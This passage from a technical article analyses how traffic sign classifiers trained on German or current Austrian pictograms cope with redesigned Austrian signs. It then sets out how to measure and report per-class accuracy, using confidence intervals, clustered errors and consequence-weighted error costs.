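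|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Austrian → new Austrian | 68.2% | 71.9% | 71.7% | 74.3% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 80.2% |
| Current Austrian → German | 80.2% | 81.5% | 81.3% | 80.6% | 75.1% | 79.8% | 83.9% |
| New Austrian → German | 73.1% | 74.4% | 72.9% | 72.6% | 70.1% | 72.6% | 75.3% |
| German → current Austrian | 81.6% | 82.9% | 82.8% | 79.5% | 74.5% | 80.3% | 82.0% |
| German → new Austrian | 78.0% | 77.2% | 78.7% | 74.9% | 71.0% | 76.0% | 77.4% |

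On familiar signs, accuracy fell from about 99.6% at level 1 to just under 95% at level 5. On unseen designs, the scores hardly changed over the first three levels. On the new Austrian signs, the Austrian classifier did worst at level 1, where the images were clearest and where it got 99.58% of the current signs right. A test on clear images would therefore have found the problem just as well.

Training on all five levels together improved the result in every direction, by 8.7 points for the current Austrian classifier on the new Austrian signs and by 1.4 points for the German classifier on the same signs. This might be because coarse images hide fine details and so make a network rely more on the larger shapes that two drawings share. But these classifiers also had 60,000 training images instead of 12,000, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

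### The designs that look most alike

Classifiers transferred worst between the new Austrian pictograms and the German ones, in both directions and with both networks. One would expect them to transfer best between these two designs because, according to Maletzky and colleagues, the new Austrian pictograms resemble the German ones more than the current Austrian ones do, especially in line thickness and amount of detail. They write that they have no explanation for the result.

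Part of the answer may be that total accuracy depends so heavily on single classes. The German classifier scored 4.7 points less on the new Austrian signs than on the current ones. The "children" warning alone accounts for 3.4 of those points, because its accuracy was 85.33% on the current drawing and 2.80% on the new one:

$$\frac{85.33 - 2.80}{24} \approx 3.4$$

The other 23 classes together account for a difference of only 1.3 points, because their large gains and losses mostly cancel. Overall style might well matter, but one unlucky pair of drawings can have a larger effect, and nobody comparing two complete sets of signs would notice that pair.

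The wrong-way sign copied into the German set also gave the current Austrian design a small advantage. For the German classifier, this can explain at most about 1.5 of the 4.7 points. The wrong-way sign is not among that classifier's six worst classes on the new Austrian design, so it scored at least 63.7% there.

Maletzky and colleagues say that their classifiers consistently transferred best between the German and the current Austrian signs. This holds for the Li-Wang network at every level of coarseness, but less so for ResNet. At levels 2 and 3, the ResNet trained on German signs did better on the new Austrian signs than on the current ones (73.58% against 70.67% at level 2). At level 2, the ResNet trained on new Austrian signs also did better on German signs than the one trained on current Austrian signs. The pattern therefore reversed in three of ten comparisons. It seems safe to conclude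 that visual similarity predicts transfer poorly, but less safe to conclude that similar designs transfer worse.

### Six classes and three quarters of the errors

Maletzky and colleagues published class scores for three of the five directions, all for the Li-Wang network trained on all levels. The table below shows eight classes with large losses, together with the scores on the familiar design. (The original tables for unseen designs label classes with icons. The names follow from the figures and the accompanying discussion, and "no motor vehicles" is the least certain of them.)

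| Class | Current Austrian, familiar | Current → new Austrian | German, familiar | German → current Austrian | German → new Austrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trucks with trailers | 99.07% | 11.87% | 98.33% | 1.13% | 15.73% |
| No motorcycles | 98.80% | 29.20% | 99.07% | 56.60% | 1.60% |
| Children | 99.00% | 59.40% | 98.13% | 85.33% | 2.80% |
| Cyclist crossing | 98.07% | 28.93% | 98.67% | 36.27% | 89.33% |
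| No motor vehicles | 99.40% | 64.53% | 98.27% | 85.80% | 48.27% |
| No mopeds | 98.33% | 90.93% | 98.67% | 42.13% | 95.93% |
| Axle weight limit | 99.67% | 98.80% | 99.40% | 71.33% | 38.93% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 97.40% | 69.87% | 99.20% | 85.47% | 98.40% |

Each class had 500 test images per run, or 1,500 in total. The German classifiers recognized 17 of the 1,500 current Austrian signs against trucks with trailers. Guessing at random among 24 classes would have produced about 62. (One passage in the paper seems to attach the figure of 1.13% to the test from the current to the new Austrian design. The table and a later passage both assign it to the German classifier on current Austrian signs.)

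Because every class is equally frequent, it is easy to work out how much of the total loss comes from the worst classes. If $a_c$ is the accuracy of class $c$ in percent and $A$ is the total accuracy, the errors of all the classes add up to $24 \times (100 - A)$, and the share of the six worst is

$$S_6 = \frac{\sum_{c \,\in\, \text{worst six}} (100 - a_c)}{24 \times (100 - A)}$$

For the current Austrian classifier on the new Austrian signs, the denominator is 24 × 19.82 = 475.7. The six worst classes lost 88.1, 71.1, 70.8, 40.6, 35.5 and 30.1 points, which adds up to 336.2, or 71% of the total. The same calculation for all three directions gives:

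| Trained on → tested on | Points lost by all 24 classes | Points lost by the six worst | Share of the six worst | Mean accuracy of the other 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current Austrian → new Austrian | 475.7 | 336.2 | 71% | 92.3% |
| German → current Austrian | 431.3 | 315.9 | 73% | 93.6% |
| German → new Austrian | 543.6 | 428.9 | 79% | 93.6% |

Familiar signs give a better baseline than the 25% that an even spread would give the six worst classes, because classes picked as the worst after a test will have more than an even share. On familiar signs, the six worst classes account for 44% of the current Austrian classifier's errors and 41% of the German one's. The loss on unseen designs is therefore more concentrated than usual.

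The three worst classes account for about half of the errors in each direction. If the German classifier got 98% of the signs right in each of the classes "no motorcycles", "children" and "no trucks with trailers" on the new Austrian design, its total accuracy would rise from 77% to 89%.

At least 13 of the 24 classes scored 95.6% or more when the German classifier was tested on the new Austrian signs. The current Austrian classifier scored above 90% on 13 classes of the same signs. The classifiers worked well on most signs and failed almost completely on a few, so describing them as "poor on unseen designs" is slightly misleading.

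The signs that classifiers recognized poorly differed across the three test directions, although trucks with trailers came close to being difficult in all of them. Only the German classifier tested on current Austrian signs did very badly on mopeds. For that classifier, the Austrian redesign would greatly improve recognition of mopeds and cyclist crossings and bring a smaller improvement for pedestrian crossings, but it would make recognition of the children and motorcycle signs much worse.

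Two of the scores deserve less weight. The German "cyclist crossing" is actually the substituted warning for cyclists, so a German classifier that fails on the Austrian sign does so partly because it had no chance to learn it. Without this class, its total accuracy on current Austrian signs would be 84.0% instead of 82.0%.

Accuracy fell on the axle weight limit sign because the German version has a different printed number. The classifier got 98.80% right across the two Austrian designs, which have the same number, but only 71.33% and 38.93% when the number changed. The German drawing could also differ in other ways that lowered accuracy, but a tester should rule out the number before blaming the redesign.

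### What the classifiers answered instead

The wrong answers were not scattered. A failing class usually lost most of its images to one or two others:

| Sign shown | Wrong answer | Current → new Austrian | German → current Austrian | German → new Austrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trucks with trailers | No trucks | 0.4% | 87.6% | 41.8% |
| No motorcycles | No trucks | 54.1% | 27.9% | 66.3% |
| Children | Cyclist crossing | 7.3% | 10.3% | 95.3% |
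| Cyclist crossing | Children | 28.4% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| No mopeds | No cycles | 4.5% | 55.3% | 2.7% |

The current Austrian classifier hardly ever mistook the new sign banning trucks with trailers for the plain truck sign, but it assigned 68.7% of the images of the new sign to "no animal-drawn vehicles". Maletzky and colleagues note that the German pictogram shows the whole truck, the current Austrian one only a small part of it, and the new Austrian one slightly more. A driver would see a truck with a trailer in all three. The motorcycle has a rider on the current Austrian and German signs but not on the new Austrian one. Experiments on the drawings themselves would be needed to tell whether the missing rider is why the motorcycle is mistaken for a truck.

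Most of the confusions go one way. The German classifier assigned 95.3% of the new Austrian "children" signs to "cyclist crossing", but only 0.5% of the cyclist crossing signs to "children". The new "children" drawing falls on the "cyclist crossing" side of the boundary that the classifier learned from other drawings, while the new cyclist drawing remains on its own side. Similarity between the two new drawings alone would likely cause mistakes in both directions.

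This also makes the German classifier's "cyclist crossing" answers unreliable. It correctly labeled 89.3% of the cyclist crossing signs, but it gave the same label to 95.3% of the "children" signs. The test contained equally many signs of each class, so more than half of the signs it labeled "cyclist crossing" were something else.

According to Maletzky and colleagues, the two networks often confused the same classes, on both familiar and unfamiliar designs. The failures are therefore unlikely to be specific to one network, but they could be specific to these images, because both networks used the same ten training photographs and the same test photographs.

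### Which mistakes matter on the road

Maletzky and colleagues counted every confusion as equally bad and suggested weighting them as future work. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) offers a simple scale for this. Level 0 is a mistake with no safety risk, such as taking a pedestrian crossing sign for a school crossing sign. Level 1 has minor effects and is unlikely to cause an accident. Level 2 may lead to a serious accident, for example when the system reads a speed limit of 30 as 80.

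That last kind of mistake could not occur in the Austrian and German test, because none of the 24 classes is a speed limit. The classes also include no stop or give-way sign, and many of the prohibitions apply only to particular vehicles. Several of the worst failures have no consequence for an ordinary car, because it may pass "no trucks with trailers", "no trucks" and "no animal-drawn vehicles" signs.

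For a truck, the danger depends on which wrong answer the classifier gives. Suppose a truck with a trailer approaches the sign that bans it. If the system reads "no trucks", the truck still stays out, though trucks without trailers would take a needless detour. If it reads "no animal-drawn vehicles", the truck drives in. The German classifier had 1.13% accuracy on the current Austrian sign and mostly misread it as "no trucks". The current Austrian classifier had 11.87% accuracy on the new sign, but its errors were more dangerous for this truck because it mostly read "no animal-drawn vehicles".

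Of the poorly recognized prohibition signs, "no motor vehicles" is probably the most important for cars. The German classifier failed to recognize it in about half of the new Austrian images. On familiar designs, the classifiers occasionally mistook this sign for "no cycles or mopeds". If many of the mistakes on the new design were the same, a car would treat a closed road as open.

Confusing "children" with "cyclist crossing" would presumably count as level 0 on the published scale, by analogy with the two crossings in its example. This seems too lenient for an automated car. Both signs require attention, but a cyclist crossing is at one place on the road, while a warning about children covers a stretch where someone may run out from anywhere. The mistake matters if the car slows down more for one sign than for the other, but it hardly matters if the system only displays the sign to a human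 driver, who can see the school.

### Errors on the familiar design as a warning

The results give little support for predicting a classifier's errors on a new sign design from its weak spots on the old one. A tester might want to do this before images of the new design are available.

On familiar signs, all the Li-Wang class scores were between 97.0% and 99.7%. One percentage point is 15 images out of 1,500, so the order of the classes within that range is partly luck. The German classifier correctly identified 99.40% of the German axle weight signs, the joint second-highest class score, but only 38.93% of the new Austrian ones. For motorcycle signs, its accuracy fell from 99.07% to 1.60%.

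A tester could have tried to predict the failures by picking the six classes with the lowest scores on familiar signs. For the current Austrian classifier, these are the two crossings, "no overtaking", "no buses", "no mopeds" and "no trucks", but only the two crossings were among the six worst on the new design. Picking six classes at random would have found 1.5 of the six worst on average. For the German classifier, the same method would have found at least one of the six worst on the current Austrian signs and at least three on the new ones. That may be slightly better than chance, but it would have missed motorcycles and axle weights both times.

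No single confusion between classes affected more than 1.9% of a class on familiar signs. The largest was the current Austrian classifier mistaking pedestrian crossings for cyclist crossings. Classifiers for all three designs mistook mopeds for cycles, and children for cyclist crossings, in around 1% of the images. Both of these confusions later rose in one direction, to 55.3% and 95.3%.

But the moped results also show that the hint is unreliable. Classifiers often mistook mopeds for cycles on every familiar design, but did so less than 5% of the time in the other two directions. Other large failures came with no visible warning. The German classifier misclassified only 0.93% of the German motorcycle signs, but it mistook 66.3% of the new Austrian ones for trucks. After training on the new Austrian design, the classifier's typical mistake on that design was to take a motorcycle for a moped,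 which is a mistake a person can understand.

If two signs are confused in the familiar design, that is a reason to look closely at how their drawings will change, but signs that are not confused in that design may still be confused in the new one.

### How far the results reach

The experiment isolates the effect of the drawings very well, but it uses a small, artificial set of images. The training images for each class came from five photographs and their mirror images, all with the same digital drawing inserted. Real panels vary a little because of printing, wear and older versions still on the road. Training on one exact drawing doesn't teach a network to tolerate such variation, so the experiment may well exaggerate the losses of a classifier trained on photographs of real signs.

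The number of classes could affect the result in either direction. Maletzky and colleagues acknowledge that a real system has to distinguish many more signs and may react differently to a redesign, although they believe that 24 classes are realistic enough for the findings to generalize. More classes mean more possible wrong answers for a redrawn sign, but they also force the network to learn finer distinctions during training, and it is unclear whether those would still hold after a redesign.

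Both networks were also small and already conventional in 2021. Their only training images of trucks and motorcycles were these signs. Many current image models are first trained on huge collections of ordinary pictures, and a model trained on thousands of photographs and drawings of trucks might be less affected by a change in how the cab is drawn. This is plausible, but it needs to be tested on signs that differ only in their drawings.

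No one seems to have independently replicated the test. The same three researchers have a related paper on the machine readability of pictograms in synthetic images, in the *Proceedings of the OAGM Workshop 2021*. Their work was part of an 18-month project on trustworthy sign recognition that ended in August 2021. *SafeSign*, the project summary by the Austrian research promotion agency FFG, lists the comparison of pictograms among its highlights but mentions no follow-up on newer networks.

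The closest later work, *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026), uses more than a million photographs in 454 classes from many countries. For each transfer test, the researchers retrained the models without the target dataset and, if that dataset came from one region, without any images from that region. They compared ordinary supervised networks, networks pretrained on unlabelled images, and vision-language models, which learn from images together with text. Transfer performance depended on the type of model, and the vision-language model CLIP did well, which is a reason to doubt that the Austrian and German figures apply to every newer classifier. However, cameras and streets change along with the signs in these tests, so they do not repeat the Austrian and German experiment.

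Maletzky and colleagues also report only which class had the largest share, not how large that share was. The size matters for a car that ignores uncertain answers. If the German classifier had classified the new "children" sign as a cyclist crossing with a share of 0.4, a simple threshold would have rejected that answer.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes a recent system for in-vehicle hardware, suggests that such a threshold works only some of the time. The system's classifier has 41 classes, and the system accepts an answer when the confidence is at least 0.60. The tests included signs from those classes in non-standard physical forms and signs outside those classes. Some of the unfamiliar signs produced low confidence. But the system classified one unknown board as a direction sign with confidence well above the threshold, apparently because the board was a blue rectangle with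 white text, like the direction signs in its training images. These are individual examples, so they don't establish a failure rate.

Repeating the Austrian and German test with a current model would be easy, because the images are tiny and Maletzky and colleagues offer their source photographs on request. Testers could also record the confidence of each answer with no extra effort. The most interesting classes would be the trucks with trailers, the motorcycles and the children. If a newer model still failed on exactly these, that would suggest the drawings are the problem. If it failed on others, testers would have to run the whole set again for every new model.

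## Measuring and reporting accuracy class by class

In the Austrian and German test, a classifier with 82% overall accuracy recognized one class about 1% of the time. A tester needs several scores to describe such a result well, and needs to know how reliable each one is given the available images.

### Scores from a confusion matrix

The usual scores all come from the confusion matrix. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of test images that show class $i$ and that the classifier assigned to class $j$. Class $c$ then has $n_c=\sum_j n_{cj}$ images, and the whole test has $N=\sum_c n_c$. Total accuracy is the share of images for which the two classes agree:

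$$A=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{c} n_{cc}$$

Two scores describe a single class. Recall $r_c$, the same thing as per-class accuracy, is the share of the images showing class $c$ that the classifier got right. Precision $q_c$ is the share of its "class $c$" answers that were right:

$$r_c=\frac{n_{cc}}{n_c},\qquad q_c=\frac{n_{cc}}{\sum_i n_{ic}}$$

For a test with $K$ classes, the macro average of recall and the worst-class accuracy are

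$$R=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c} r_c,\qquad r_{\min}=\min_c r_c$$

Precision has a macro average too, computed in the same way. The score that bears most directly on a redesign is the change in recall from the old drawing to the new one:

$$\Delta_c=r_c^{\text{new}}-r_c^{\text{old}}$$

Tests of a new sign design need the old design as a baseline because some classes are harder to recognize than others. In *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026), an ordinary network recognized 91.4% of the automobiles but only 62.5% of the cats in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, although it had trained on equally many of each. A sign class with 63% recall on a new design might also have had 63% recall on the old one.

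If a test contains both designs, each class needs two rows in the confusion matrix, one per drawing.

### Total accuracy depends on how common each class is

Since $n_{cc}=n_c r_c$, total accuracy is the recall of the classes weighted by how often each class occurs in the test:

$$A=\sum_c w_c\, r_c,\qquad w_c=\frac{n_c}{N}$$

Take an invented example. One class makes up 1% of the images, and the classifier reads it correctly 2% of the time. It reads every other class correctly 99% of the time. Total accuracy is

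$$0.01\times 0.02+0.99\times 0.99=0.980$$

or 98.0%. Had the classifier read the rare class as well as the others, the total would have been 99.0%. The near-complete loss of a sign costs one percentage point, and nobody looking at 98.0% would suspect it.

The weights $w_c$ are the class frequencies in the test set, which may differ greatly from those on any real road. A reader who knows the recall of every class can substitute the frequencies for a motorway or a town centre and calculate a new total, which is impossible from the published total alone.

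Precision changes even more with class frequency. Suppose a classifier has 99% recall on a class and also gives that label to 1% of other signs. In a balanced test with 24 classes, its precision for the class is $0.99/(0.99+23\times 0.01)$, or 81%. On a road where the class makes up 1% of the signs, the same classifier's precision is $0.0099/(0.0099+0.0099)$, or 50%.

### Two networks with the same accuracy

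TS-1M, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues with 454 classes of very unequal size, provides a real example of this. The table gives results for five of the 19 models they tested. All five were trained on images from the same sources as the test images, so the results do not measure accuracy on unseen designs. The last two columns cover only classes with fewer than 40 test images.

| Model | Total accuracy | Macro precision | Macro recall | Accuracy, rare classes | Macro recall, rare classes |
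|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | 92.44% | 91.88% | 84.78% | 83.14% | 78.91% |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 92.34% | 85.83% | 88.11% | 83.34% | 83.07% |
| MobileNetV3 | 92.65% | 88.76% | 86.53% | 80.90% | 80.71% |
| ConvNeXt | 94.28% | 91.46% | 90.86% | 87.84% | 87.05% |
| CLIP | 95.33% | 93.10% | 90.84% | 92.91% | 92.95% |

The Vision Transformer is a large general-purpose image network, and ShuffleNetV2 is a tiny one for cheap hardware, with about 1/38 as many weights. Their total accuracies differ by 0.1 points, but ShuffleNetV2 is 3.3 points ahead in macro recall, the average of the recall for each class. Over 454 classes, that is equivalent to raising recall from 0% to 100% in 15 classes. These gains have little effect on total accuracy, so they must be mostly in classes with few images.

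The two networks rank in the opposite order on macro precision, with the Vision Transformer 6 points ahead. This is probably because the Vision Transformer seldom predicts a rare class, so it misses many rare signs but is usually right when it does predict one. Which behaviour is better depends on whether missing a sign or wrongly reporting one does more harm in the car.

All 19 models had lower macro recall than total accuracy, by between 3.4 and 7.7 points. The choice of score also affects which model ranks first. In Zhao and colleagues' table, CLIP leads ConvNeXt by a full point in total accuracy but trails it by 0.02 points in macro recall, which is effectively a tie. They nonetheless write that CLIP leads on every measure.

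A class with 40 images makes up 0.017% of the TS-1M test set, so misclassifying every one of them would lower total accuracy by less than 0.02 percentage points. A separate score for rare classes is therefore useful. MobileNetV3 is slightly ahead of the Vision Transformer and ShuffleNetV2 in total accuracy but more than 2 points behind both on rare classes. CLIP's accuracy is only 2.4 points lower on rare classes than overall, while MobileNetV3's is 11.8 points lower. Raising the limit for rare classes to 50 images changes the results little, with CLIP at 92.56% and the other models between 81.79% and 88.29%. Newly redrawn signs will be rare in photograph collections for years, so rare-class accuracy is probably a better guide to how a model would handle a redesign than total accuracy is, although the rare signs in TS-1M are not new drawings.

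Precision on a rare-class subset can be misleadingly high, because the subset leaves out the common signs and therefore every case in which a classifier mistakes a common sign for a rare one. This probably explains much of why ResNet50, the benchmark's baseline network, has a macro precision of 94.6% on the rare classes but only 87.2% on the full test.

Rare classes are also not always the weakest. CLIP's macro recall is 92.95% on the classes with fewer than 40 test images and 90.84% over all classes, so its weakest classes must include some with 40 or more. Testing only the rare signs would miss these classes.

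### A macro average can hide a collapsed class

The macro average gives every class the same weight, so rare classes count as much as common ones, but the failure of a single class can still be hard to notice. If one of $K$ classes falls from 99% to 2%, the macro average drops by $97/K$ points, which is 4 points with 24 classes and 0.2 points with 454. In the invented example above, a classifier with 454 classes would have a macro average of 98.8%, which is even higher than its total accuracy.

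Balancing the test set doesn't help either. If each class has the same number of images, every $w_c$ is $1/K$ and total accuracy equals the macro average. Maletzky and colleagues used total accuracy as their main score because their classes were balanced, but that score still didn't show the failure on trucks with trailers.

*No One Left Behind* (Du and Wu, 2023) found the same thing in research on unbalanced training data. It compared five published methods on a 100-class image collection with a balanced test set. Mean accuracy ranged from 42% to 51%, but worst-class accuracy stayed between 2% and 5%. Researchers had been competing on mean accuracy, which one class near zero barely lowers. Du and Wu also found that the classes with the fewest training images were not consistently the worst.

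They propose two other averages, the geometric and the harmonic mean:

$$G=\left(\prod_{c} r_c\right)^{1/K},\qquad H=\frac{K}{\sum_{c} 1/r_c}$$

For two classes with accuracies of 1% and 99%, the ordinary mean is 50%, the geometric mean is 10% and the harmonic mean is 2%. Du and Wu then retrained the last layer of the strongest network to raise the geometric mean, and averaged the new layer's outputs with the old layer's. Accuracy on the worst class rose from 5% to 15%, but the ordinary mean fell from 51.2% to 49.8%, so anyone comparing only ordinary means would have rejected the change.

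The harmonic mean, however, can exaggerate differences between very low scores. Calculated from the published class scores, it is about 20% for the German classifier on current Austrian signs and about 60% for the current Austrian classifier on the new Austrian signs, although their total accuracies are 82% and 80%. Most of that gap comes from the worst class, which scored 1% with the German classifier and 12% with the Austrian one. Recognizing a sign 12% of the time is about as useless as recognizing it 1% of the time, so the 40-point difference is misleading.

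For a redesign, it seems better to state the worst-class accuracy directly, along with the number of classes below a limit such as 90%. The tester should set the limit before seeing the results. A count such as "five of 24 classes below 90%" is easy to understand, and it doesn't depend on how far the worst class falls below the limit.

### How many images a class needs

Accuracy for a single class is measured on far fewer images than overall accuracy, and the usual formula for uncertainty works badly with small samples. If a classifier gets 18 of 20 images right, the textbook 95% interval is $0.9\pm1.96\sqrt{0.9\times0.1/20}$, which runs from 77% to 103%. If it gets all 20 right, the interval shrinks to a single point at 100%, even though 20 images are too few to rule out errors.

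Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, examined this problem for tests of language models, where each answer is also either right or wrong. They simulated thousands of small tests with known true accuracies. Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, which for a measured recall $r$ on $n$ images is

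$$\frac{r+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence. It never goes outside 0 to 100%, and the free software library SciPy can compute it. For 18 of 20 it runs from 70% to 97%, and for 20 of 20 from 84% to 100%. So a perfect score on 20 images is compatible with a classifier that misreads one sign in seven.

To claim that errors are rare, a tester needs many images without any error. If the true error rate is $\varepsilon$, the chance of $n$ correct answers in a row is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Requiring this chance to be at most 5% gives

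$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}\ \approx\ \frac{3}{\varepsilon}$$

| Error rate to rule out (95% confidence) | Error-free images needed |
|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 |
| 5% or more | 59 |
| 1% or more | 299 |
| 0.1% or more | 2,995 |

(The Bayesian formula that Bowyer and colleagues give as an alternative to Wilson's treats all accuracies as equally likely beforehand and requires one image fewer in each case.) These numbers apply to one class. Showing an error rate below 1% for each of 24 classes would take 7,176 images, all classified correctly. If one image of a class is misclassified, that class needs 473 images instead of 299.

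A test of a redesigned sign often needs far fewer images, because the failures it is meant to detect are large. Ten images are enough to find out that a classifier fails on a sign, but showing that it works takes many more.

### Copies of one photograph

All these formulas assume that the images are independent, which degraded copies of one photograph are not.

How much this matters depends on the correlation $\rho$ between results on images from the same photograph. With $m$ versions of each photograph and $n$ images altogether, the test is about as informative as

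$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent images. With $\rho=0.2$ (an invented value), 500 versions of a single photograph are worth about five independent images, while 50 versions of each of ten photographs are worth about 46. At $\rho=1$ every photograph counts once, however many copies the tester makes.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured the effect in tests of language models. One reading test, DROP, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages of text, and a model that misunderstands a passage gets several questions wrong at once. Miller calculated a standard error that takes the grouping into account:

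$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}^2+\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{g}\sum_{i\neq j}(s_{ig}-\bar s)(s_{jg}-\bar s)}$$

Here $s_{ig}$ is the score on question $i$ of group $g$, $\bar s$ is the mean score and $\mathrm{SE}$ is the ordinary standard error. For the reading test DROP, the corrected standard error was 1.34 points instead of 0.44, about three times as large. The 9,622 questions were therefore about as informative as 1,000 independent ones. For another reading test the correction was only 10%, so the effect has to be measured each time.

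For traffic signs, each group should contain all photographs of one physical sign and all copies of those photographs, so a whole GTSRB track counts as one group. The TS-1M test set also includes artificially altered copies. If these are spread evenly, they make up roughly a quarter of the images, so a rare class with 39 test images may contain about 30 different photographs.

Miller's formula fails if a class has only one source photograph, because no formula can estimate the variation between photographs from a single one. The deviations from the mean cancel, so the standard error comes out close to zero even though the true uncertainty is large. The class scores in the Austrian and German test have this problem.

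Formulas of this kind are also unreliable when there are only a few photographs. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, both the ordinary and the clustered intervals were too narrow when the test was small. They got adequate intervals from a Bayesian model that gives each group its own accuracy and estimates from the data how much the groups differ. A simpler option is to score each physical sign as one unit and accept a wide interval.

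### Noise in the worst class

Worst-class accuracy also depends partly on chance, and more so as the number of classes grows. Suppose a classifier has a true recall of exactly 95% on each of 43 classes, and the test has 20 independent images per class. The chance that a particular class scores 80% or less is 1.6%, but the chance that at least one of the 43 does is about 50%. A tester would then report a worst-class accuracy of 80% or less even though the classifier's true recall is the same on every class. With 200 images per class, the lowest score would typically be around 91 or 92%.

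The ordinary confidence interval assumes that the tester chose the class before seeing the results, so it can mislead when a class is picked because it scored worst. If such a class has a true accuracy of 95% but scores 16 out of 20, its Wilson interval is 58% to 92%, which excludes the true value. One remedy is a wider interval. Dividing the 5% risk of error among 43 classes gives $z=3.25$ and an interval of 44% to 95%. Where possible, it is better to collect fresh images of the apparent worst classes and score only those, because the new score isn't affected by bad luck in the first test.

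Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that the problem is general. They studied models that treat groups of people differently, but the mathematics is the same for classes of signs. Every common measure of the differences between groups, including the gap between the best and the worst, came out too large on average, and more so with many small groups. For the variance they could calculate the excess exactly. If $\sigma_c$ is the standard error of the score for class $c$, then

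$$\mathbb{E}\left[\text{measured variance}\right]=\text{true variance}+\frac{1}{K}\sum_c\sigma_c^2$$

In one of their simulations, the true accuracy was 80% in each of 100 groups of 50 members, so chance alone gives the measured accuracies a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/50}$, or 5.7 points. Subtracting the last term of the equation corrects the estimate. Lum and colleagues warn against bootstrapping the result (resampling the data to see how much a score varies) because this adds more noise. In this simulation, the bootstrap intervals missed the true value in all 1,000 repetitions, even after that subtraction. Correcting for both sources of noise produced intervals that contained the true value 99.7% of the time.

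Small samples can also hide a failure, a point *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) makes about comparisons between groups in general. A model with a true recall of 60% on a class has an 8% chance of a perfect score on five test images.

Sampling noise is very unlikely to explain a collapse in a class's recall. A class with a true recall of 95% has about a one in 90 million chance of scoring 50% or less on 20 independent images. Noise matters more when measured recall is in the 80s or low 90s (percent), where a tester may spend weeks investigating a drawing that was never a problem.

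Training also adds noise to the accuracy of individual classes. *Fair Comparison* (2021) compares networks trained on datasets of finely distinguished categories, such as car models. Accuracy on single classes varied between networks in ways that overall accuracy didn't reveal, and the networks disagreed less on datasets where accuracy was high. Accuracy is usually low on unseen sign designs, so networks could well disagree more on those. A tester who can retrain the classifier should do so several times before blaming a sign's drawing for low accuracy. A tester can't retrain a finished product, so the results apply only to that one trained network.

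### Weighting errors by consequence

Every score so far counts all mistakes as equal. To put less weight on confusions between similar messages, such as the pedestrian and the cyclist crossing, a tester assigns a cost $C_{ij}$ to answering $j$ when the sign shows $i$, with $C_{ii}=0$, and computes the average cost per sign:

$$L=\sum_i w_i\sum_j C_{ij}\,\frac{n_{ij}}{n_i}$$

The weights $w_i$ should reflect how often each sign occurs on the road, if those frequencies are known. If every mistake counts as 1 and the weights are the sign frequencies in the test set, $L$ equals $1-A$.

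Two hypothetical classifiers are each tested on 1,000 signs. The first makes 10 minor mistakes and 4 serious ones, such as misread speed limits. The second makes 30 minor mistakes and 1 serious one. The first has higher total accuracy, at 98.6% against 96.9%. But if a serious mistake counts 20 times as much as a minor one, the weighted error totals are 90 for the first and 50 for the second, so the second is better.

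The obvious objection is that the 20 is made up. Nobody can say whether misreading a speed limit is 20 or 200 times as bad as mixing up two crossing signs, and a manufacturer could pick whichever number makes its product look good.

This is a fair objection to publishing $L$ alone, but it doesn't favour total accuracy, which also has weights. Total accuracy counts a misread speed limit as exactly as bad as a mixed-up crossing, and hardly anyone believes that. A decision also rarely requires an exact weight. The second classifier makes 20 more minor mistakes and 3 fewer serious ones, so it is better whenever a serious mistake is more than $20/3$, or about 7, times as bad as a minor one. People who disagree about the exact weight may well agree that it is above 7. If they don't, the choice between the classifiers depends on a value judgement, and the tester should say so.

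Lum and colleagues argue that a measurement can't determine which differences between groups are acceptable, because this depends on where the model will be used. For signs, it depends partly on the vehicle, so a separate cost table for each type of vehicle is more honest than a single table that compromises between them.

In practice, the small number of serious mistakes is a bigger problem than the arbitrariness of the weights. Because these mistakes are rare, the weighted score depends mostly on a few images. If two classifiers are equally prone to serious mistakes and make five between them, a split of 4 to 1 or worse occurs 37.5% of the time. The apparent advantage of the classifier with fewer could easily be luck, and giving serious mistakes a weight of 20 doesn't make it more certain. Counting them separately, with an interval, shows how uncertain the comparison is.

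### What to put in a test report

The core of a report should be a table with one row per class. Here are two rows with invented results, for a test with one photograph of each of 60 different signs per class and design:

| Class | Signs per design | Recall, old design | Recall, new design | Change in points | Most common wrong answer, new design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trucks | 60 | 98% (91 to 100%) | 95% (86 to 98%) | −3 (−12 to +5) | No buses (2 of 60) |
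| No motorcycles | 60 | 97% (89 to 99%) | 35% (24 to 48%) | −62 (−73 to −47) | No trucks (31 of 60) |

Recall has Wilson intervals. The intervals for the change use Newcombe's method, which combines the Wilson intervals of two independent samples. But if the same scene appears with both drawings, Miller advises calculating the difference scene by scene. When there are several pictures per sign, the table should report the number of pictures and the number of signs, as Miller recommends for questions and passages.

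Below the table, the report should give the total accuracy with the class frequencies behind it, the macro average, the worst class, and the number of classes under the limit that the tester set in advance. If the classifier was trained several times, the report should also give the range of each score across the training runs. It should list every class that the tester left out or drew a substitute for, and count serious mistakes separately, stating how the tester defined "serious".

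Finally, the report should include the complete confusion matrix for each design, as counts, not just percentages. A reader who disagrees with the tester's limit, class frequencies or error weights can then recalculate the scores with different ones.

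## Which parts of a sign the classifier uses

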